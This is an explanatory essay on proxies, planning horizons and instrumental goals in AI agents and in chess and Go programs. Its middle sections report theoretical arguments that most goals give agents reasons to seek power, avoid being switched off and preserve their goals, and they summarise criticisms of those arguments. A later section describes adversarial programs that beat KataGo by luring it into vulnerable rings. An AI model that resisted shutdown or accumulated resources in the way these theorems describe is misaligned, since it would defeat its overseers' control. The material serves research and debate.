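How far ahead an agent needs to plan depends heavily on the discount factor. With one step of look-ahead, the limit on the loss is 18 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 198 at 0.99. Halving that limit takes seven further steps at 0.9 and 69 at 0.99. Giving an agent a more distant objective without extending its planning therefore leaves it more exposed to errors in its proxies.

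### When the model is wrong too

So far the agent has known exactly what its actions do. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* adds a term to the limit for errors in the agent's model of the world. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, value estimates lie between 0 and 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the model misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability of what happens next, the extra term is 1.8 however far the agent looks ahead. With twenty steps of look-ahead and completed plans, the limit rises from 0.28 to about 2.1. Looking further ahead reduces the harm from a bad proxy but not from a bad model, which is one reason the short plans in Jiang and colleagues' experiments did so well.

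A better estimate of future reward can make up for a short planning horizon. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* describes a simulated humanoid that starts on its back and earns more reward the higher it raises its body. Sitting up brings a quick gain, but the humanoid has to give up some of that gain to stand. With a short horizon and no learned value function, it sat up quickly but couldn't find the movements needed to stand. With a 64-step horizon, about half a second, and a value function trained on its own experience, it learned to stand consistently. The method's exploration also helped, so the value function may not account for all of the improvement.

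An agent can't directly measure ε, the largest error in its value estimates, without knowing the true values. But it can run Wentworth's check, which compares each estimate with the value implied by the best next move. Singh and Yee cite a result that if the two never differ by more than δ, ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.05, no estimate is wrong by more than 0.5. The guarantee requires checking every state, which is impossible in chess.

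Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss of discounted reward may hide a complete failure. With a discount factor of 0.85, a goal worth 10 that is fifty steps away is worth only 0.003 now, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

### Overriding a proxy and ceasing to use it

A planner that looks further ahead reliably corrects a proxy that serves only as an estimate. It overrides the proxy once the loss from following it is large enough compared with the discounted error. If the proxy is part of the objective, a longer horizon changes only how much of it the agent will give up for other things. That change can favour the distant goal, as with the agent that waits twenty steps for a larger reward, or the proxy, as with the agent that shuttles along Klassen's line for ever.

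Abandoning a proxy takes more than this. The firm that closed its warehouse still relied on its faulty estimates, but applied them a month later. An agent can do without an estimate if it searches all the way to the end, or if learning replaces the estimate with correct values, as happens with Wiewiora's second learner. Both are possible in small problems but rare in large ones.

Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent still uses a proxy. If the estimate for D on the driver's map fell from 10 to 5, the program would explore D first but still return the same 9 km route. An experimenter who varied the estimate and looked only at the chosen route would conclude that the program did not use the estimate. They would need a record of the search to see that the program uses it at every step.

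Each of these calculations compares policies by a fixed objective, so the agent values the same things for their own sake at the end as at the start. None of the results therefore describes an agent that stops valuing a proxy.

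## Interim aims that a longer horizon strengthens

A firm that hopes to last for decades has more reason to keep cash in the bank than one that will close next month. Money, information, working tools and open options differ from quarterly sales in that they help with many different plans, so their value tends to grow with the number of plans still to come.

Suppose a tool costs 5 now and saves 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.8, the savings are worth 4 in total, so the agent shouldn't buy it. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 9, so the agent should buy it.

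Keeping options open becomes more valuable in a similar way when an agent expects to learn something. Suppose a firm can make one of two products and will find out next year which one customers want. The right product will then be worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. If the firm commits now, it collects a subsidy of 2 but has only an even chance of choosing correctly. With a yearly discount factor of γ, committing is worth 2 + 5γ and waiting is worth 10γ, so the firm should wait if γ is above 0.4. Once it knows what customers want, it has no reason to keep waiting.

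### Why most goals favour open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that know exactly how their world works and always choose the best policy. They asked which actions are best for most of the goals such an agent might have. A graph smaller than theirs is enough to show the main result. An agent stands in front of two doors:

- the left door opens on a corridor that leads to room A;
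- the right door opens on a corridor that leads to room B and room C.

The agent spends one step in a corridor and then stays in a room forever. Each corridor and each room has its own reward per step.

If any set of rewards makes the left door better, swapping the rewards of the two corridors, and those of rooms A and B, makes the right door better. The right door then offers everything the left door did before the swap, plus the choice of room C. Every arrangement that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right. The reverse isn't true, because some arrangements favour the right door only because of room C. For example, if one place has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the right door is better in three of the five cases.

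To define "most" in the theorem, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

The discount factor determines how much the extra room matters. At 0, only the rewards in the corridors count, and neither door has an advantage. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that the right door is better is 50 per cent at a discount factor of 0, 52 per cent at 0.1, 62 per cent at 0.5 and 67 per cent at 0.9. It can't rise much further, because an agent with a discount factor near 1 does best by heading for the best of the three rooms, and two of them are on the right. With nine rooms on the right, the chance would approach 90 per cent.

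Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the reward per step that an agent could get after leaving it, averaged over the goals the agent might have. In the two-door graph, the left corridor has a power of 1/2 and the right corridor 2/3, whatever the discount factor. A longer horizon gives this difference more weight relative to the rewards in the corridors.

The exact symmetry between the two doors is rare in larger worlds. Turner and colleagues proved a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent avoids ending up in any one final state. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like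 the game's score. Designers often represent switching an agent off as a single final state too, so the result suggests that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The agent doesn't have to want options for any of this to hold. If room B has the highest reward, the agent would do just as well with a right door that led only to B. The theorem describes what an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal should expect. The firm waiting to hear what customers want is different, because it benefits from having a choice. Even an agent that benefits from options will give them up once it has settled on a plan, as Réti gave up his most versatile piece when he saw a forced win.

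### From optimal policies to trained agents

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to using the theorem to predict how real AI systems will behave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mainly addresses the argument that AI agents with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can find a resource useful for nearly all its goals and still not sacrifice everything else to get it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

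Thorstad also questions the shuffling of rewards. An agent acts on the rewards it has, even if most rearrangements of them would lead it to choose differently. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts greatly increases the number of shufflings that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one.

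The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then neutralise a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland. But a sensible agent would probably value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are much the same. In that case, we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states, which also weakens the argument about switching it off.

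Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accepted that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than pick them at random, but thought it might be hard to find ones that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem beyond perfect planners to any way of choosing that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. They also speculated that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that this speculation goes well beyond what they had proved and needs its own argument.

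According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), learned policies tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. If Turner was right that trained agents generally don't end up pursuing reward, this condition often fails, and researchers would need to know which goals training produces before they could apply the theorem to them.

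Thorstad expects training on a wide range of material to prevent the cruder errors. He asked GPT-4o about the game in which an agent learned to collect keys it had no use for, and the model replied that hoarding keys without opening chests would be counterproductive. This shows that the model could tell the means from the end when someone described the game to it, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act after being trained in a world full of chests.

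J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, tests the idea with a different model in *Instrumental Divergence*. The model is a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, which may concern the steps it takes as well as where it ends up. If the agent makes only one choice, between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. A series of choices, however, produces a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose the agent sees ten prizes one at a time and must either take the current one or wait for the next. It will take the first only if it prefers that prize to the other nine, and the chance of that is one in ten.

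A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the game can last ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. An agent equally likely to adopt any of these plans would therefore probably start by playing roulette.

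Gallow also separates the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but becoming one isn't worth the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by gathering resources or improving itself. Whether a general-purpose aim is worth pursuing depends on how long it takes to bring benefits, as with any delayed reward.

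The theorem still holds despite these objections, but together they remove most of its power to predict what any particular system will do. It gives a good reason to expect patient agents to care more about keeping their options open when nothing else is known about their goals. But developers usually know something about the goals they are training for, and an agent may care about what it does along the way.

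### The cake and the restaurant

Because money and tools are useful, an agent might seize as much of them as possible. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that the agent's response depends on whether its current task is an end or a means.

In one thought experiment, a cook's only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The cook doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. There is no cocoa, so getting some becomes an instrumental goal. The cook has a reason not to break the eggs or melt the oven while getting it, because the cake needs both. An instrumental goal therefore comes with an implicit condition that the agent shouldn't spoil its other subgoals, whereas a terminal goal like the cake has no such condition.

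Suppose the cook is a chef who wants only the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders the cake. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so it makes sense to protect anything they might need. It also makes sense to put the eggs back where the other chefs in the kitchen will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish, so the chef leaves them free for others, whereas a chef who cared only about this cake might take them all.

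Suppose the chef has six eggs and the cake needs three. Using all six would make the cake better by 1 unit. But there is a 30 per cent chance of a later order that is worth 10 units and needs the other three eggs, so using them now would lose the restaurant 3 units on average, and the chef saves them. On the restaurant's last night, with no orders to come, the chef could use all six. A longer horizon makes eggs more valuable, but it also limits how many the chef should use on any one dish.

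Wentworth and Lorell hope to build AI on this pattern. Such an AI might have no terminal goal, and would avoid interfering with any of the subgoals that most agents share. They think it would then be corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it and would not interfere with their plans.

A commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Two agents that know they share a goal will make their actions easy for each other to follow, whether or not the goal is instrumental. The commenter expected an AI that pursued only generally useful subgoals to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect anyone with different ends. Wentworth and Lorell had acknowledged that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city.

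The reply was that the hope depends on the conditions attached to subgoals. If these conditions are roughly the same for many different terminal goals, an agent that respects them will get along with agents whose goals it doesn't share. It might still build many batteries, but only in ways that don't harm other plans and that keep the batteries available for those plans.

The critic found this more persuasive and restated it with the example of a paperclip maker building factories. One safeguard is to check every step against the final goal, which an agent without a final goal cannot do. Another is to make only local, reversible changes, which are unlikely to ruin any plan. Another commenter suggested that a single planner could instead charge each of its subplans a price for whatever it uses up, including clean air. The critic thought this was mostly right and became less confident that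 fixed constraints would emerge in practice.

The reply answers the objection only if such shared conditions exist, which is still a hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell list defining them exactly as future work. For now, their argument gives good reason to expect restraint among the parts of one agent or among agents with a common goal, but much weaker reason to expect restraint towards outsiders.

### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

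Restraint can also fail inside an agent. Suppose an agent wants caffeine, decides on coffee and assigns one of its parts to get it. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent as a whole settles for tea. The part should now stop, but if it has been built to pursue coffee by any available route, it may keep pressing for a trip to the coffee shop or interfere with the parts making tea.

This agent as a whole never valued coffee for its own sake, and it foresaw the result correctly. It assigned the pursuit of coffee to a part of itself that treats coffee as an end, so to an observer the agent seems unable to give coffee up.

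The critic of Wentworth and Lorell gave the example of pursuing money, which is harmless until it damages the ends it was supposed to serve. The process that holds the final goal must therefore be able to stop or change its subprocesses without watching them constantly. Supervision strict enough to prevent a few harmful actions may also prevent many useful ones. The alternative is to use subprocesses that tend to cooperate and to stop when asked.

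Subgoals are more likely to outlive their purpose in longer plans. If a subgoal has a 1 per cent chance of losing its purpose each week, the chance that it is obsolete is about 4 per cent after a month and 41 per cent after a year. An agent that plans years ahead and delegates its subgoals needs a reliable way to cancel them.

### Whether an agent has a reason to keep its goal

Keeping its present goal might seem to be an agent's most widely useful interim aim, since an agent that loses a goal will probably stop working towards it. Gallow's model supports this in simple cases. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. There are three possible outcomes, and the agent keeps its desires in two of them. If its preferences over the three are independent and random, the chance that its favourite involves keeping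 its desires is two in three.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. The paper accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but argues that dropping one is not irrational, because there is no moment when the agent has the goal and fails to pursue it.

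A critic of the paper illustrates the argument with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any goal she has.

The paper's argument resembles the wide-scope view of means and ends, which Way defends in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*. On this view, rationality requires a person either to intend the necessary means or not to intend the end. Marian could therefore satisfy the requirement by giving up on having a blue wall. It is less clear that she satisfies it on the first day, when she still wants the wall blue but skips a step she knows is necessary.

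The main reply to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* in its LessWrong discussion is that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she has the goal and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it. One of the paper's authors answered that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have by the time they fail.

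Much of the disagreement depends on how an agent scores the future. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can either make ten a day for five days, or make ten today and then switch its goal to baking cakes. If it considers only today, both plans give ten paperclips and it has no reason to prefer either. If it considers all five days and judges them by its present goal, keeping the goal gives 50 paperclips and switching gives 10. Such an agent has a reason to protect its goal, and that reason gets stronger as its horizon gets longer.

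An agent that instead judged each future day by the goal it would have that day might want to switch to a very easy goal. The paper's author didn't assume either method. He thinks an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it happens after the agent has lost that goal.

The critic thought AI systems would probably judge the future by their present goals, because people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for making a very useful system that doesn't. The author found this plausible but pointed out that it relies on AI resembling the minds we know, whereas the original claim was supposed to hold for any sufficiently intelligent agent, however alien.

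## How chess and Go programs treat material, territory and score

The rules of chess and Go fix the final goal, so an observer can tell when a program acts against a proxy and whether it gained from that. Programmers hand-coded the proxies in the first chess programs, and later programs learned their own from the results of millions of games.

### Counting pieces where the search stops

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began with a perfect player that is easy to describe and impossible to build. If a program could tell whether any position was won, drawn or lost, it would only have to look one move ahead. Nim, a game of removing matches from piles, has a simple formula that does this. Chess has no known formula, and a program that worked out every line to the end would have to go through about 10^120 of them. A chess program therefore has to stop short and rely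 on a value function. As an illustration, Shannon offered one that adds up White's lead over Black in several respects:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's. The first six count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w counts weak pawns of three kinds, and m counts legal moves. The king's weight of 200 puts checkmate on the same scale as the proxies and outweighs all of them combined. A line in Réti's game that ends with the capture of the black king scores 188 on pieces alone, because White is 12 points behind in the other pieces.

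The program works back from these scores on the assumption that each player picks the best move available. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. White plays the first, even if a mistake by Black would make one of the others much better.

Piece counts are misleading in the middle of an exchange. After White takes Black's queen, White is nine points ahead until Black takes back. Shannon proposed that the program keep searching, for up to about ten moves, until neither side had a check or a threatened capture to deal with. The formula would then only have to measure advantages that outlast the search, such as extra material and sound pawns.

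According to Shannon, a program of this kind will readily sacrifice a queen for checkmate or for more material later, as long as the combination ends within the program's computing limits. Deeper search finds more such combinations, so the program overrides the piece count more often. It still uses the count to score every line of play that stops before the end of the game.

### The horizon effect

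In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Hans Berliner, a world correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist, used the term "horizon effect" for the errors that arise because a program's search has to stop somewhere. The program can't take account of anything that isn't reflected in its score for the last position it searches.

Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, describes a position in which Black's pawns have trapped a white bishop. White's program searches three half-moves ahead, a half-move being one player's turn. If the bishop retreats, Black advances a pawn and wins the bishop. If White first pushes a pawn to attack a knight, Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the search ends just before Black's other pawn can advance. By the program's count, White has saved the bishop and lost only a pawn, but White will lose the bishop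 as well.

On its next turn the program detects the threat again and selects something else to give up. Berliner expected it to trade a rook for a bishop next, and had watched programs do this for five or six moves, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position. The program loses these pieces because it follows the piece count, and each loss appears smaller than the loss of the bishop. Someone who saw only the moves might mistake them for sacrifices like Réti's.

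ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon* shows a cruder mistake in the same position. The bishop retreats, a pawn attacks it, and the bishop takes the pawn. A program that stops searching there counts an extra pawn, although it is about to lose the bishop.

Programs can also take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn two moves from becoming a queen. If White pushes it at once, Black has to give up a knight for it. A program that searches three half-moves ahead pushes the pawn because this wins material, but White then has to force mate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. Playing two quiet bishop moves first would have secured the new queen without letting Black trade the knight for the pawn.

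Some programs of the time searched their preferred line two half-moves further to check it. This exposes a threat that is one move away but not one that needs two moves. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon could not solve the problem. One proposed remedy was to examine the final positions by the same rules as the rest of the search, instead of considering only captures there.

A similar failure can occur when no pieces are at risk. In an endgame where White was a pawn ahead, Berliner predicted that the programs of 1974 would move the king to the most central square available, because their scores rewarded a central king, and would then have to move it away on the next turn. The winning plan was to walk the king round the edge of the board and attack Black's undefended pawns. The first steps lowered the score, and the pawns were too far away for the search to reach the benefit.

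### Games in which deeper search makes play worse

Chess programmers generally found that deeper search improved play, but Nau (1980) showed in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in infinitely many games it makes decisions "more and more random".

The example in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) is a game devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each square of a board contains a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. That player's natural proxy is the number of 1s left on the board.

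This proxy is reasonable but far from perfect. Suppose four squares remain, two of them contain 1s, and it is the first player's turn to cut. If both 1s are in the left column, the first player keeps the right column and wins. If each column has a 1, the second player wins no matter which column the first player keeps.

Nau calculated how often a player who searches to a given depth and then counts 1s will choose correctly between a winning half and a losing one. With seven or fewer moves left, deeper search tended to help. As games grew longer than that, an extra move of search more often lowered the chance of a correct choice, unless the search came very close to the end.

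A small calculation shows how this can happen. Call a position lost if the player to move will lose against best play. Nau set the proportion of 1s at about 38 per cent to give both players a reasonable chance, which makes about 38 per cent of positions lost as well. Suppose the count misjudges one position in ten and its errors are independent. To recognise a lost position by looking one move further, the program has to judge both of the resulting positions correctly, which it does only 81 per cent of the time. Its error rate on lost positions therefore rises from 10 to 19 per cent. On won positions the rate falls to 7 per cent, because the program only has to find one good move. But lost and won positions alternate down the tree, so the gains and losses compound:

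| Moves of search before counting | Lost positions misjudged | Won positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 18% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that the count is equally accurate at every depth. In Pearl's game the count becomes much more accurate towards the end, but Nau found that deeper search could still lead to worse moves.

Chess mostly avoids the problem of deeper search making play worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises earlier research that found the problem worst in games with many possible moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and a proxy that takes only a few values. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead will probably still be well ahead two moves later, so one position helps predict the next, whereas the squares in Pearl's game are independent. The mathematical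 model in *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) also suggests that the problem disappears when the proxy's errors are modelled more realistically. Even so, researchers have found parts of chess in which deeper search makes play worse.

### How AlphaZero decides what to search

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess but no piece values. Its neural network has two outputs: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program uses both to decide which lines to explore. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's design. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of:

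V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average estimate from the positions explored after the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well in the search, and the second is larger for moves with a high policy probability that the search has tried relatively rarely.

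The policy is a rule of thumb, and it can keep the search from examining a sacrifice properly. Suppose the search has tried a queen sacrifice once and estimated its value at −0.8, while a quiet move averages 0.1. If the policy gives the quiet move a probability of 60 per cent and the sacrifice 2 per cent, the search won't return to the sacrifice until it has made about 6,800 tries, far more than the 800 a move that AlphaZero used in training. If the policy gives the sacrifice 20 per cent, the search returns to it after about 80 tries.

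In training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each search to help it discover unexpected moves. Wu noticed that this was sometimes not enough, because a good move could look bad on the first try and not be tried again. KataGo therefore guarantees, during training, a minimum number of tries for any move it has tried once. In a search of 600 tries, the minimum for a move with a probability of 2 per cent is about five.

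After each game, training adjusts the value estimate towards the actual result and the policy towards the moves the search tried most. If search keeps finding that a certain kind of sacrifice wins, the policy will suggest it sooner. Search thus corrects these learned rules of thumb, which then guide later searches.

This kind of search can also play worse when it searches more. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can happen even with perfect estimates, in artificial games where every wrong move by a winning player throws away the win. Their proof requires the search to explore moves far more evenly than usual. For a search of 100 positions, the constant that controls exploration has to be at least about 330, so the program searches losing moves almost as much as winning ones. In their experiments, less extreme settings also produced the effect in some games.

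### What AlphaZero learned about material

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether familiar chess concepts could predict the network's value at different stages of training. For each saved copy of the network, they took 100,000 positions and found the weights w and constant b that best fitted:

value ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

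Each c is a concept, such as material, king safety or mobility, as measured by the chess program Stockfish 8. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Material began to predict the network's evaluation of a position after about 16,000 of the million training steps, when the other concepts contributed little. King safety, threats and mobility became useful predictors from about 32,000 steps, but material remained a strong predictor as training went on. In a separate fit that used only the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps, although the network had never been shown those values.

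Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at samples of 100 games between successive copies of the program. The copy saved after 16,000 training steps misjudged exchanges and lost material to the copy from 32,000. The copy from 64,000 steps made long-term sacrifices for an attack, which the 32,000-step copy sometimes underestimated. The copy from 128,000 steps was better at judging which attacks would fail, and it sometimes accepted its opponent's sacrifices, defended, and won with the extra material. The program therefore learned what pieces were usually worth and later learned to recognise exceptions, rather than simply giving material less weight as it improved.

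This is good evidence that AlphaZero overrides material in particular cases, but it is harder to establish whether the network ever stops using it. McGrath and colleagues could recover a simple difference in piece count more accurately from the later layers of the trained network than from the early ones. Stockfish's more elaborate measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces became harder to recover in later layers, perhaps because the network uses it in an intermediate calculation and then discards it. They note that their method finds correlations, so the network may be using something correlated with a concept rather than the concept itself.

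AlphaZero's network also accounts for some captures that Stockfish leaves to search. McGrath and colleagues used the network's internal activity to predict Stockfish's score, and examined the positions where the prediction was least accurate. In all twelve of these positions where the prediction favoured White too strongly, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish searches through an exchange before it relies on a score, but AlphaZero may have to stop halfway, so its network's estimate needs to include the pending capture.

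### Giving away points to win at Go

In Go, players place stones on a board and score a point for every place they occupy or surround at the end. The second player usually gets an extra 7.5 points to compensate for moving second. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, became known for moves that gave away points when it was ahead. Such moves make sense for a program that maximises only its chance of winning. Suppose it leads by 20 points and can either keep the whole lead and win 98 per cent of the time, or give up five points to settle the last unclear part of the board and win 99 per cent of the time. It should give up the points. If all its moves are certain to win, the margin doesn't affect its choice, so it may also give up points without improving its chances.

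The size of the lead was an interim proxy here, and the program overrode it for the sake of the result. People do this too. Wu observes that strong players of many games seek simple positions when winning and complicated ones when losing.

Wu wanted KataGo to be more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. A student who wants to know which of two moves is better learns little from a program that rates both as certain wins. KataGo therefore maximises the sum of two terms:

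u_win = 1 for a win and −1 for a loss

u_score = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin in points, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins. The constant c, which sets how much points matter, was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that.

With this objective, KataGo makes the opposite choice in the example. On a full-size board b is 19, and x₀ is 20. If the margin is treated as certain, keeping the lead gives a win term of 0.96 and a score term of 0. Giving up five points raises the win term to 0.98 but lowers the score term to −0.066. The five points are now worth about 3.3 percentage points of winning chances, while the safer move gains only one percentage point.

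The formula also limits how much KataGo gains from a larger winning margin. Winning by 40 points instead of the expected 20 adds about 0.21, and winning by 60 adds only another 0.08. The score term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win is worth more than 0.6 and any loss less than −0.6. KataGo will therefore never choose a certain loss by a small margin over a certain win, but it may take slightly more risk to win by more.

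KataGo's objective includes points, so searching deeper won't make it disregard them. AlphaGo and KataGo may predict the same results in a won position and still choose different moves, because their designers gave them different objectives.

KataGo also uses points in training, where its network learns to predict the final score and who will own each place on the board, as well as the result. When a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but a wrong prediction about that corner does. Wu found that these extra predictions made learning more efficient even at around professional strength. They help the network learn from a proxy without rewarding the program for pursuing it.

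### A weakness that deeper search does not remove

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Judging whether a group can escape capture is a basic skill. KataGo plays far better than any human, but it had a serious weakness in judging groups that form a ring.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found the weakness by training an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but couldn't see or change the network's internal settings. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game early. After they blocked that trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, and then to capture the ring. Training the second adversary took about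 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting well beyond human strength. A visit is one pass of the search through the tree of possible moves. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often revised this estimate only one move before the adversary captured its ring of stones.

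Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo 10 million visits a move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 58 to 84 per cent, but even 58 per cent is remarkable for a program that an amateur can beat.

Extra search helps so little because the network makes the same mistake in nearly every position the search reaches. It rates the ring as safe now and still rates it as safe ten moves later, so a longer search gives much the same answer until it reaches the capture. The policy may also steer the search away from the moves that would save the ring. The limit described earlier on the harm from a bad estimate relied on discounting, which doesn't apply in Go because a loss 100 moves away counts as much as a loss on the next move.

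The ring attack is strong evidence that a far-sighted program can keep following a faulty rule of thumb, but not that KataGo values its rings. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning collapses once its search reaches the capture, as one would expect if the error is in its forecast.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

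### Training against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began to include games that started from positions with these rings. These games made up 0.08 per cent of the total at first, yet by May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo network that used just 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

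Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the contest with later networks. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which played at a superhuman level with 64 visits, one new adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits by capturing rings. Another won 91 per cent at 512 visits with an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. After KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training, a further adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

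The researchers also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final adversary won 42 per cent of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type used in language models. KataGo's developer had suggested that the older type might learn a local test for safe groups that fails on large rings. The transformer lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary retrained against it, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same weaknesses as the program rarely creates positions that expose them.

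More search lowered the adversaries' success in every case, but by very different amounts.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | None | 100% |
| 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before any defence | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, before any defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
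| After nine rounds of defence, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence, against a newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

For the undefended network, 2,400 times as much search reduced the adversary's wins only from 97 to 72 per cent. After nine rounds of defence, eight times as much search almost eliminated the new adversary's wins, plausibly because training had corrected much of the network's evaluation of positions. The search would then have had fewer mistakes to correct and could have found them without looking as far ahead as the capture. But the correction was incomplete, since the adversary from the ninth round remained effective against the same network even with far more search.

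These results come from networks trained up to May 2024, and they don't establish how versions from 2025 and 2026 would fare against an adversary trained to beat them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Over their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. They suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them, or training it against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself.

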